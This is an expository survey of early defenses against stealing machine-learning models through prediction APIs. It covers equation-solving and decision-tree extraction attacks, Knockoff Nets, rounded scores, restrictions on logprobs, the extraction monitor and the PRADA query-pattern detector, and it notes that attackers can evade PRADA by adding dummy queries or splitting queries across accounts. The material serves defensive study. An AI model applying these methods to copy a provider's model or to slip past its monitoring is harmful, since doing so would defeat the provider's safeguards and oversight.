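# Early defenses against model stealing through prediction APIs, 2016 to 2020

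## Prediction APIs, model extraction and the four kinds of defense

Companies that train machine-learning models often sell predictions and keep the model private. Customers send inputs, such as photographs or the details of loan applications, through a prediction API, which returns predictions without revealing the model. But a customer who collects enough inputs and their predictions can use them to train another model. Building a copy of a model from its answers to chosen queries is called model extraction, or model stealing. Researchers call the model behind the API the victim model and the attacker's copy the surrogate model.

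Model extraction is older than commercial prediction services. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described an attack on simple linear classifiers in 2005, but most of the literature dates from 2016 onward, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers. Nearly all of the early work concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes.

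### What an API returned in 2016

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five services: Amazon, Microsoft, BigML, Google and PredictionIO. Each returned a label for the input, and all but PredictionIO also returned confidence scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to each class. The label is then the class with the highest score, or top label. The scores were highly precise, with five decimal places from BigML and sixteen significant digits from Amazon.

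Amazon charged only $0.0001 per prediction. Google and BigML let the owner of a model charge other users, and Google set a minimum of $0.50 per thousand queries. Amazon and Google kept trained models on their servers, so even customers who had supplied the training data had to pay for each prediction. A provider that recovers training costs through these fees loses money if a customer can copy the model after a few hundred queries.

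### The extraction loop

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) describe a five-step attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. First, the attacker collects a few inputs of the kind the model handles. For a model that reads handwritten digits, ten images of each digit are enough. Second, the attacker chooses an architecture for the surrogate. Knowing only that the inputs are images, the attacker can choose a convolutional network, the standard design for vision at the time. The number and size of the layers mattered fairly little in the paper's experiments. Third, the attacker sends the inputs to the API and records the answers. Fourth, the attacker trains the surrogate on the recorded pairs. Fifth, the attacker uses the surrogate to construct new inputs whose answers should be informative. The attacker then repeats the last three steps with the new inputs until the queries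 or the money run out.

The choice of inputs matters because an attacker cannot query every possible input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels has 256^784 possible values. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as input, the surrogate model failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like digits.

To train the surrogate, the attacker usually minimises the cross-entropy between the recorded answers and the surrogate's own outputs. If y is the victim's answer for one input, written as one number per class, and q is the surrogate's output, the loss for that input is

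L = −Σₖ yₖ ln qₖ

where k runs over the classes. The training algorithm adjusts the surrogate's parameters to lower the sum of this loss over all recorded answers. When the API returns only a label, y has a 1 for the top label and zeros elsewhere, a hard label. When it returns scores, y is the whole score vector, a soft label. Engineers already used soft labels for a harmless purpose, knowledge distillation, in which they train a small network to imitate a large one that they own.

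### Why a score is worth more than a label

A victim model that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes might return the scores 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02 for a photograph, so the top label is "cat". The table gives the loss of three possible surrogates on this photograph.

| Surrogate's output (cat, dog, fox) | Loss against the label "cat" | Loss against the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.47, 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
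| 0.51, 0.02, 0.47 | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.27 |

The surrogate in the top row matches the victim exactly. With the label as the training target, its loss is no lower than that of a surrogate that confuses the animal with a fox, and much higher than that of one that is sure the animal is a cat. With the scores as the target, it has the lowest possible loss.

A label for one of three classes carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. Three probabilities that sum to one, given to five decimal places, can take about five billion values, so they carry at most about 32 bits. They carry far less when a confident classifier returns nearly the same scores for most inputs. The scores for this photograph also show that it lies near the boundary where the victim switches from cat to dog. An attacker who saw only labels would have to alter the photograph step by step until the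 label changed, and would need about ten queries to locate the boundary to one part in a thousand.

For simple models, the scores can reveal every parameter. Logistic regression, a classifier with one weight for each input feature, computes the score f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)) from its weights w and a constant β. Rearranging gives ln(f/(1−f)) = w·x + β, which is linear in the unknown parameters. A model with d features has d+1 unknowns, so an attacker can solve for them with d+1 independent queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this equation-solving attack to recover two-class models with 41 queries on average, a number that does not grow with the amount of training data. On Amazon's service they copied a ten-class digit recogniser of 650 parameters with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for seven cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. They had trained the target models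 in their own accounts, and they informed the services in February 2016.

Equation solving does not work on decision trees, because a tree returns the same score for every input that reaches the same leaf. The researchers instead used the exact score, together with the label, to identify the leaf. By varying one feature at a time and watching for a change in the score or label, they rebuilt a 26-leaf credit-rating tree on BigML with 1,150 queries.

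These victim models were small. For neural networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units, the equations have no direct solution, so the attacker has to minimise the loss numerically. With about 5,400 queries on average, the copy's answers still matched the victim's more than 99.9% of the time. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried this approach on their deep image classifiers in *Knockoff Nets* and got results no better than chance.

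### What the copier wants, and how to measure it

One reason to extract a model is to avoid paying for its use. A customer who expects to make more queries than the extraction requires saves money by copying the model first, and a competitor could sell the copy's predictions. Another reason is to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with an alteration, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. To find the right alteration, an attacker normally needs to know how the model's output responds to each part of the input, which the API hides. With a copy, the attacker can compute this locally, craft the input, and send it to the original model. Spam filters and malware detectors are obvious targets. Tramèr and colleagues named a third motive, inferring private training data, which is also easier with a copy.

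The two main aims of model stealing, commercial use and evasion attacks, call for copies of very different quality. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy that they had trained on MetaMind, an online deep-learning service that returned only labels. Their surrogate, which started from 150 images of digits, was only 81.20% accurate, yet the classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built with it. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate, and the classifier still mislabelled 78.72% of its adversarial examples. A defense that makes a copy too inaccurate for commercial use may therefore leave it good enough for an evasion attack.

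Accuracy, the share of test inputs that the surrogate labels correctly, is the natural measure when the attacker wants free use of the model. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which surrogate and victim give the same label, right or wrong. (Tramèr and colleagues call it extraction accuracy; Oliynyk and colleagues, like much of the later literature, call it fidelity.) The two can differ. If victim and surrogate are each 90% accurate but err on different inputs, they may agree on only 80%. The attacker can also measure agreement, since it requires only the victim's answers, not correct labels. Agreement depends on the test inputs. One neural-network copy made by Tramèr and colleagues agreed with its victim on 98.17% of inputs resembling the training data and on 94.32% of inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. When the goal is evasion, the direct measure is transferability,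 the share of adversarial examples built on the surrogate that also fool the victim.

Results for accuracy or agreement mean little without the query budget, which is the number of API calls an attacker can make. Oliynyk and colleagues also divide the number of queries by the number of the victim's parameters, since larger models generally take more queries to copy. Equation solving needs between one and four queries per parameter.

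### The attacks that serve as tests

Equation solving is the usual test for defenses of simple models. For neural networks, researchers mostly turned to two other attacks.

Papernot and colleagues built their surrogates with Jacobian-based synthetic queries. The attacker shifts each input collected so far by a small step in the direction that most changes the surrogate's score for the victim's label, queries the victim for the shifted input's label, and retrains the surrogate. The collection doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. The method aims to find the victim's decision boundaries with few queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a later defense, this is why its surrogates are much less accurate than those of other attacks.

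Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy and colleagues, queries the victim with natural photographs that may have nothing to do with its task, and trains the surrogate on the returned scores. For instance, the attacker might query a bird classifier with pictures sampled from ImageNet, a large public image collection. Most of these are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike the data the victim learned from. The attacker need not know the victim's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API would cost as little as $30. Later attacks replaced the public photographs with images from a generator network, but according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), these need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Researchers still use Knockoff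 Nets, which is one of the two attacks in the experiments of *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

### Four kinds of defense and what they must balance

The simplest defense is to return less information, by rounding the scores or giving only the top label. A provider can also monitor queries and raise an alarm when a customer's requests look like an extraction attack, as *PRADA* (2018) does. A third defense is to alter the probabilities, often while keeping the top label, so that a surrogate model trained on them is less accurate. The fourth, used by a scheme called DAWN, is to give deliberately wrong labels to some inputs, known as a trigger set. A stolen copy will reproduce those labels, and the owner can later check for them. Sceptics argue that any answer useful to a customer is also a training example for a copier, so a defense can only make extraction harder.

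Returning less and returning misleading scores aim to prevent a good copy, while monitoring and marking aim to detect one. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that detection does not protect a model on its own. The owner learns that someone is stealing the model or has already done so, and must then block the account or go to court.

These defenses must be judged first by how much accuracy or agreement with the original model the copy loses at a fixed query budget, or by how many extra queries the attacker needs to make up the loss. A hundredfold increase in queries would raise the cost of copying the Amazon digit recogniser from seven cents to seven dollars, and the cost of copying the image model from $30 to $3,000. Whether either sum deters an attacker depends on what the copy is worth.

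Defenses can also harm honest customers. A bank that passes doubtful loan applications to a human officer needs accurate scores to identify them. A monitor may lock out a customer whose work is merely unusual, and a defense that uses a trigger set may deliberately give some customers wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues held that any cut in what an API returns must leave it useful for honest applications. Nearly a decade later, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) listed the balance between protection and performance among the field's unsolved problems.

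The remaining test is a defense-aware (or adaptive) attack, designed by someone who knows which defense is in place. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a defense that added random noise to answers near the victim's decision boundary, so that no single answer there was reliable. Attackers who knew this sent the same input many times, observed how the answers varied, and set up equations whose solution approximated the answer without the noise. Testing the defense only against an attacker who sent each input once, and so trained on the noisy answers, would have made it look stronger than it was.

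## The case for returning less: rounded scores and labels only

A provider can defend a model by returning only as much as its customers need, which Tramèr and colleagues called API minimization. They based their case for it on their own attacks. Equation solving and the search that rebuilds decision trees both need confidence scores, and several of the attacks also exploited incomplete queries, in which the attacker leaves some input features blank. A service should therefore drop both scores and incomplete queries if its customers can do without them. This simple change would block most of the attacks in the paper. The researchers also copied models from labels alone, using up to a hundred times as many queries, so they did not claim that the change would prevent copying.

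### What incomplete queries give away

Amazon's service counted a blank feature as zero, so an attacker could fill in one feature at a time and solve for one weight at a time. By default the service also sorted each numeric feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight, without telling the customer where the bin edges were. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by moving a feature along its range until the score changed. For a model that predicts income from census data, the whole attack took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. If the service had returned only labels, the attacker would have noticed a bin edge only where crossing it changed the label.

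When a query to one of BigML's decision trees lacked the feature needed for the next split, the tree stopped there and returned the prediction stored at that point. An attacker could begin with a completely blank query, which stops at the root, and then fill in one feature at a time to see which changed the answer. Repeating this at every level reveals the tree from the top down. Without incomplete queries, the attacker has to start from a random complete input and work outward from leaf to leaf. The table gives the number of queries and the share of test inputs on which the copy agreed with the original for four public trees.

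| Tree | Leaves | With incomplete queries | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 100%, 1,150 queries | 100%, 1,722 queries |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 100%, 29,609 queries | 100%, 101,057 queries |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 100%, 4,013 queries | 92.45%, 3,652 queries |
| Email Spam | 219 | 99.70%, 21,808 queries | 87.20%, 42,324 queries |

Refusing incomplete queries helps, but an attacker who still receives exact scores can copy two of these trees perfectly. It also makes the API harder to use for honest users. A bank whose applicants skip a question on the form would have to guess the missing value before asking for a prediction.

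### From a rounded score to a bare label

Between rounding the scores and returning the top label alone, a provider has a middle option, which is to return scores for only the few most likely classes. For the cat photograph described earlier, the answers would look like this:

| What the API returns | Answer | Possible answers | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, two decimals | cat 0.51, dog 0.47, fox 0.02 | 5,151 | 12 bits |
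| Top class and its score, two decimals | cat 0.51 | about 200 | 8 bits |
| Top label | cat | 3 | 1.6 bits |

The full set of scores could carry at most 32 bits at five decimals, so even rounding to two decimals removes well over half of that.

Returning only the top scores protects a model to a degree that depends on its number of classes. It does nothing for a two-class model, because the missing score is one minus the returned score. Amazon's ten-class digit recogniser had 64 input features, and each full answer supplied nine independent equations, so 65 well-chosen queries would in principle be enough to copy it. If the API returned only the top three scores, each answer would supply three equations and the minimum would rise to 195. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy that model, so the restriction would hardly hinder an attacker with the same budget.

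### Rounding against equation solving

The effect of rounding is clearest in two-class logistic regression, where each equation the attacker solves contains the logit of a score f, ln(f/(1−f)). A score of 0.8808 gives a logit of 2.00. If the API rounds the score to 0.88, the attacker gets 1.992, a small error.

The rounding error in the logit grows quickly as the score f nears 0 or 1, because a small change in f changes the logit by about 1/(f(1−f)) times as much. This factor is 4 at a score of 0.5, about 9.5 at 0.88 and more than 1,100 at 0.9991. A score of 0.9991 has a logit of 7.01, but it rounds to 1.00 at two decimals, and the logit of 1.00 is infinite. The attacker then loses an equation and knows only that the true score was at least 0.995 and the logit at least 5.29. But the attacker chooses the inputs, and can replace the lost equation by querying a point closer to the decision boundary,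 where scores are near 0.5.

Rounding scores introduces small errors into a copied model's weights, but the copy can still give almost all the same labels as the original. Suppose a logistic regression model has a single feature x, which runs from −1 to 1, with a weight of 1.5 and a constant of 0.5. The attacker queries x = 0 and x = 1 and receives 0.62 and 0.88, rounded from 0.6225 and 0.8808. Solving the two equations gives a weight of 1.503 and a constant of 0.490. The true model changes its label at x = −0.333, and the copy does so at x = −0.326. The two models disagree only on inputs between those points, about 0.4% of the range.

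Tramèr and colleagues attacked softmax models (logistic regression for more than two classes) whose scores were rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, so BigML, which already reported five, gained no protection from its rounding. With four decimals, a score is off by at most 0.00005. In a two-class model, that moves a logit near the boundary by about 0.0002, which would rarely change a test input's label.

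At three and two decimals the attack got worse, but it still did far better than the best attack with labels only. Rounding to two decimals can move a logit near the boundary by 0.02, a hundred times as much as rounding to four. In a model with many classes, rounding also turns many small scores into 0.00, so the attacker can no longer tell which of those classes are more likely than others. The attacker fits a softmax model by minimising a loss, so these zeros do not stop the calculation as they do in the two-class case, but they give the copy slightly wrong targets. A rounded score still shows how close an input lies to a boundary, which a label does not. The largest of these models had 650 parameters, so the experiment does not establish how rounding affects an attack on a deep network.

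### Rounding against decision trees

Rounding did more damage to the attack on decision trees than to equation solving, where a rounding error shifts a weight only slightly. The tree attack identifies each leaf by its label and score together. If two leaves have the same label and scores of 0.8731 and 0.8694, an attacker can tell them apart at four decimals, but at two decimals both scores become 0.87. An attacker who moves from one leaf to the other by changing a single feature then sees no change in the output, concludes that the tree does not split on that feature, and may never explore the branches beyond the split.

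For most of the classification trees, rounding scores to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack, which used each leaf's label and score to tell leaves apart. Many leaves already had the same label and score before any rounding. A leaf's score depends on how many training examples reached it and how many of those had the predicted label, so small leaves with the same counts get the same score. The Steak Survey tree, which a BigML user trained on 430 records, has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs of label and score. The Email Spam tree has 219 leaves and two classes. Rounding to two decimals allows at most 202 pairs, so some of its leaves must share one.

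The attack kept working on two trees, IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance, until the scores had only two decimals. Tramèr and colleagues do not explain why. The number of classes is a plausible reason for the IRS tree, which predicts one of 51 labels. Even at two decimals, there are more than 5,000 possible label-score pairs for its 318 leaves. This cannot explain the Email Importance result, because that tree has only two classes and, at full precision, 55 distinct label-score pairs for 109 leaves.

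Rounding the scores did not weaken the attack on regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class. In the two trees that the researchers attacked, one for medical charges and one for the price of Bitcoin, every leaf had its own predicted value, so the prediction identified the leaf. The provider could round the prediction too, but the prediction is what customers pay for.

Removing scores altogether also looks most valuable for decision trees. For trees with only yes-or-no features, the work required by the score-based attack grows with the number of leaves times the number of features. The work required by the best label-only method that Tramèr and colleagues knew of grows with 2 to the power of the tree's depth. For a yes-or-no tree with the shape of the Email Spam tree (219 leaves, 46 features and a depth of 29), the leaves-times-features figure is about 10,000, while 2 to the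 power of the depth is about 540 million. They did not test any label-only attack on trees, so this compares known algorithms and does not rule out a more efficient one.

### What honest customers do with scores

The argument for API minimization depends on customers being able to do without scores, and many cannot. Some need scores to set their own thresholds. Suppose a shop loses $500 on each fraudulent order it misses and spends $20 on each order it checks. It should check every order with a fraud probability above 0.04. A two-class API that returns only the top label flags an order when the probability exceeds 0.5, and the shop cannot lower that threshold. Scores rounded to two decimals would be enough for this shop, but one decimal would not, because 0.04 would become 0.0.

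Scores also let people decide what to look at first. A reviewer with time for 50 cases out of 1,000 wants the 50 most suspicious, and identical labels don't rank the cases. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company offers approved organisations an image classifier for child sexual abuse material whose signals help them prioritise images for human review.

Customers can also use scores to decide whether to ask a person at all. Reducto, a company that sells a document-classification API, returns a confidence score for every category and advises customers to send a document to a human if the top score falls below a threshold such as 0.6. The scores are coarse because each is the fraction of a category's criteria that the document met, so a category with three criteria can score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' suggestion that applications may need scores,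 but only at lower precision. Rounding affects such customers little, but the softmax experiment showed that it also hinders the attacker little. A provider could instead distort the scores, which raises different problems for both sides.

### What providers return in 2025 and 2026

Providers of language models face the same choice on a much larger scale. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. APIs that return these probabilities usually give their logarithms, called logprobs, so a probability of 0.88 becomes −0.128. A developer who asks the model to answer "spam" or "not spam" can use the logprobs as confidence scores.

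In July 2025 Google added logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications, and Google listed high-confidence classification among the uses. About a year later the newest models no longer offered them. On Google's forum, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was "WAI" (working as intended), with the explanation that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is thin evidence of company policy, but it is consistent with the error message another developer quoted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. That developer had been running a classifier on the scores when they stopped.

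OpenAI has restricted logprobs by type of model. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer showed a working request to GPT-4.1 nano, an older model, for the 20 most likely alternatives to each token. This is the "top few classes" option applied to a very long list of classes. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which is possible with GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that its interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field of the response empty.

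Narrower services have kept logprobs. Microsoft still documents them for four speech-transcription models, so that customers can judge how confident the model was in its transcript. Google has also tried limiting the number of scored answers. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reported that, after three calls, they got an error about a maximum number of requests with logprobs per day. Such a cap limits how many scored answers an attacker can collect without making each answer less informative, but it also makes the scores useless to any customer with more than a handful of inputs.

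The documentation does not give model extraction as the reason for any of these limits, and there may be other reasons. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, so the probability of the final word may be a poor measure of whether the answer is right. Customers have still lost something they used. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved to GPT-5 mini asked others for a different way to score confidence.

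Users who receive only a label can sometimes estimate the score by sending the same question many times and counting the answers. This doesn't work on an ordinary classifier, which gives the same label every time, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If it answers "spam" with a probability of 0.88, a hundred calls will typically put the estimate within about 0.03 of that. An attacker can do the same, so withholding a language model's score means that learning it takes about a hundred calls instead of one.

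## The case for watching the queries: the extraction monitor and PRADA

Rounding or withholding scores affects honest customers as well as attackers. A provider that watches the queries can keep giving everyone exact answers until it has a reason to suspect someone. An attacker needs many answers and picks inputs for what they reveal about the model, while honest customers pick inputs because they want to know the answers. Their query streams should therefore look different, even if no single query looks suspicious.

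Digital watermarking already used this idea. A watermark detector checks whether an image carries a hidden mark, and someone who wants to remove the mark can send it altered copies of the image until it stops recognising them. To catch this, researchers already counted the queries that fall close to that point. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) noted that nobody had tried this in machine learning, and applied it to the decision-tree attack of Tramèr and colleagues. That attack locates each split in the tree by binary search, so many of its queries land close to a split. The defense draws a narrow margin around the splits and computes the share of queries that fall inside it, averaged over the tree's leaves. Simulated honest customers ended with a share of at most 0.2. With an alarm at 0.3 that blocked further access, the attack recovered no more than 20% of the leaves on any of five trees. On the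 largest, a wine-quality tree with about 89 leaves, it ended after 978 queries with 11% of the leaves. Without the defense, it recovered all of them in 9,615 queries.

### The extraction monitor

In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues tried to measure how much each customer of a machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS) provider had learned about a model. Their monitor runs on the provider's cloud, where it has access to every query and answer, and reports an "extraction status" as a percentage. The model's owner chooses the percentage that triggers a warning. The researchers also suggested that a provider could charge more per query as the status rises. They designed the monitor for decision trees and gave it two alternative measures.

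The first measure, information gain, needs a validation set, which is a sample of records with known classes that the owner supplies. The entropy of this set S measures how mixed its classes are:

Entropy(S) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of records in class i. With logarithms to base 2, a set divided evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with a single class has an entropy of 0. The monitor trains its own decision tree on the customer's queries and answers, much as an attacker would. It then sorts the validation records into the leaves of this tree T. The better the tree, the purer the leaves, and the information gain is the resulting fall in entropy:

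IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σₗ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · Entropy(Sₗ)

where Sₗ is the group of records in leaf l. The extraction status is the gain of the customer's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree.

Suppose a lender's validation set contains 50 loans that borrowers repaid and 50 that they did not, so its entropy is 1 bit. The lender's tree sorts them into two leaves of 50, each with 90% of its records in one class. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the information gain is 0.531. The tree built from a customer's queries also has two leaves of 50, but each has only 80% of its records in one class, so its gain is 0.278. The extraction status is 0.278/0.531, or 52%. The customer's tree classifies 80 of the 100 loans correctly, compared with 90 for the lender's. A copy can therefore already be useful at a status of 52%, and an owner who waited for 90% might get the warning too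 late.

The second measure, coverage, avoids storing old queries and retraining trees. Each leaf of a decision tree with numeric features is a box in the space of possible inputs, such as all applicants between 30 and 45 with an income between $40,000 and $60,000. If two inputs reach the same leaf, so does every input in the box that has them at opposite corners. The monitor therefore keeps only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the customer's queries to that leaf. These limits mark out the part of the leaf whose label the customer can work out for certain, provided that the API's answers identify the leaf, as BigML's did. The status is

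Σᵢ pᵢ · (volume the customer has covered in class i) / (total volume of class i)

where pᵢ is the share of class i in the training data.

For example, a decision tree might have two features that both run from 0 to 10, and a single split at 4 on the first feature. It rejects applicants below the split, who make up 30% of the training data, and approves the rest. Customer A sends (1, 2) and (3, 7), which the tree rejects, and (5, 1) and (9, 6), which it approves. Customer B sends (0, 5) and (2, 9), which the tree also rejects, and (6, 4) and (10, 9), which it approves.

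| Customer | Covered in the rejected region (area 40) | Covered in the approved region (area 60) | Extraction status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 31% |
| B | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| A and B together | 21 | 40 | 62% |

If the owner had set the warning threshold at 50%, neither customer would trigger it alone, but the two together would. Their joint figure exceeds the sum of their individual figures because the merged boxes include the gaps between the original ones.

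To find such groups, the monitor would ideally check every combination of customers, but 100 customers can form about 75 million groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which starts with the customer who has learned most and repeatedly adds whoever raises the joint status most. This takes 490 checks for a group of five, but it can miss a group whose members look unremarkable until all of them are combined.

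### What the monitor measured

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four BigML trees that Tramèr and colleagues had trained for their own experiments. Simulated attackers sent either random queries or the queries of the tree attack. The coverage status followed the accuracy of the attacker's copy fairly closely. Information gain was higher than the copy's accuracy early in the tree attack, because the attacker recovers one leaf at a time and ignores whatever else the queries reveal, while the monitor's tree uses all of it. An owner might reasonably prefer the higher figure, since a cleverer attacker could train on the same answers. Coverage has no meaning for categories such as a person's state of residence, so the researchers reported only information gain for one of the four datasets.

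They also simulated ten attackers running the tree attack at the same time. After 1,000 queries from each, the coverage status was 28% for one attacker, 51% for three together and 69% for five. Each added attacker contributes less, presumably because their queries overlap.

The experiments included no honest customers, so they did not measure the rate of false alarms. *PRADA* objected that a legitimate customer may well explore large parts of the input space. A bank with applicants of every age and income would gradually cover much of the lender's tree without intending to copy it. The monitor measures what a customer could have learned, and it cannot distinguish a large legitimate customer from someone stealing the model.

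Volume is also an awkward measure when there are many features. A customer whose queries span 90% of a box along each of 10 features has covered 0.9^10, or 35%, of its volume. For an image of 784 pixels, the same calculation gives about 10^−36. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* that the monitor could not be extended to neural networks. That seems too strong, because the abstract of the 2018 conference version of *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* reports results for neural networks as well as trees. The original paper proposed that the monitor train a simpler proxy model, which would work for information gain but not for a measure based on leaves.

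### How PRADA works

Mika Juuti and colleagues at Aalto University wanted a detector that would work for any model and any training data. PRADA, the detector they built, makes no attempt to judge whether a single query is malicious or how much a customer has learned. It looks only at how far apart a customer's queries are. For each new query it does the following:

1. It takes the class that the victim model predicts for the query.
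2. It measures the distance from the query to every image in a reference set, which holds earlier queries from the same customer with the same predicted class. For images, the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. It adds the smallest distance to a list D, which covers all classes.
3. If the smallest distance is above a threshold T for that class, the query joins the reference set. PRADA then resets T to the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for that set, unless this would lower it.
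4. Once D contains more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and computes a statistic W on the rest.
5. If W is below a detection threshold δ, which the provider chooses, PRADA raises an alarm.

The threshold T keeps the reference set small by leaving out near-duplicates. The first query in a class enters the set with a recorded distance of 0. If the next two lie at distances 8 and 10, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 4.3 and T is about 1.7. A fourth query at a distance of 0.5 would go into D but not into the reference set. If the fourth query were instead at a distance of 9, it would go into both, and T would rise to about 2.8.

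W comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers could have come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For n distances it is

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance and x̄ is the mean. The constants aᵢ depend on where the smallest, second smallest and later values of a normal sample of that size would be expected to fall. The top of the fraction estimates the spread on the assumption that the data are normal, and the bottom measures the spread directly. W is close to 1 when the two agree and lower when they do not.

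A sample of five distances shows how W behaves, though it is far too small for PRADA. For this sample size, the constants are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. W is 0.99 for the evenly spread distances 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and 0.55 for 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. The researchers tried two other normality tests and chose this one because its statistic differed most between honest and attacking customers.

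### Why an attack should leave spikes

Juuti and colleagues based their expectation about honest customers on geometry. The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is almost normally distributed. The squared distance between two random images is a sum of hundreds of squared pixel differences, and sums of many small random terms tend towards a bell curve. They expected an honest customer's images to vary in a similarly natural way.

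The assumption that honest customers' distances are normally distributed is more a plausible guess than a derived result. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, and PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier image, not to a random one, so the assumption has to be tested by experiment. In the examples the paper plots, the distances for 200 honest queries to a digit classifier and 600 to a traffic-sign classifier were both close to a bell curve.

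Jacobian-based synthetic queries follow a different pattern because the attacker controls the step size. Each new image is an old one with every pixel moved up or down by a fixed amount. If the step is a tenth of the range from black to white and the image has 784 pixels, the distance between the old image and the new one is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. This distance is the same for every image, except where a pixel is already too close to black or white to move the full step. Hundreds of queries then have a nearest neighbour at almost the same distance, and D has a tall spike there. The distances between the attacker's original natural images lie elsewhere, so the mixture is far from normal and W falls.

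### What PRADA caught, and how soon

*PRADA* reports tests on two neural networks, one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the other on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The attacks were the Jacobian-based one, a line-search attack by Tramèr and colleagues that starts with random images and then homes in on boundaries, and two new attacks by Juuti and colleagues. One of the new attacks pushed images towards randomly chosen classes with a larger step, and the other randomly changed the colours of traffic signs. The table gives the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

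| Model and δ | False alarms | Line search | Jacobian-based | Random-class | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, excluding sequences of photographs | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most of the alarms came soon after the attacker switched to informative queries. The Jacobian-based attack on the digit model began with 100 natural images, so PRADA needed only 20 synthetic ones to detect it. On traffic signs the attack began with 430 natural images, ten for each class. The line-search attack spent its first 5,000 queries on random images, which look normal to PRADA, and the alarm came only after that. The delay cost the provider little, because this attack barely works on deep networks. Even with 102,400 queries, its copy of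 the digit model agreed with the victim on about 6% of test images, less than random guessing would achieve. (The agreement figures in *PRADA* are F-scores that give every class equal weight, so they differ slightly from a plain share of images.)

How good the attacker's copy already is when PRADA detects the attack matters more. Juuti and colleagues had improved how the copy was trained, and with only the 100 natural digits it already agreed with the victim model on 83% of test images. With 102,400 queries, agreement would have reached 98%. For traffic signs, agreement was 32% at the start and 62.5% after the full colour attack. PRADA would therefore have reduced the digit copy's agreement by 15 percentage points, which may or may not make the copy worthless.

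Early detection did more against evasion attacks. Juuti and colleagues measured a strict form of transferability, counting only adversarial examples that produced the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. The random-class attack raised this transferability from 6.5% with only natural images to 39.3% with the full budget for digits, and from 16.9% to 84.8% for traffic signs. If an alarm was raised, a provider that blocked the attacker at that point would have prevented most of this gain.

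PRADA completely missed the random-class attack on the traffic-sign model when δ was 0.87, the highest value that gave no false alarms in any of the honest scenarios. The attack's large step happened to produce distances that resembled those of honest traffic-sign queries. Raising δ to 0.94 caught the attack after 440 queries, but it also caused many false alarms for one kind of honest customer.

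All four attacks tested used artificial images. The tests did not include Knockoff Nets, and *D-ADD* later found that its natural photographs hardly change the distances between queries. Juuti and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker could evade detection by adding dummy queries or splitting the queries between accounts.

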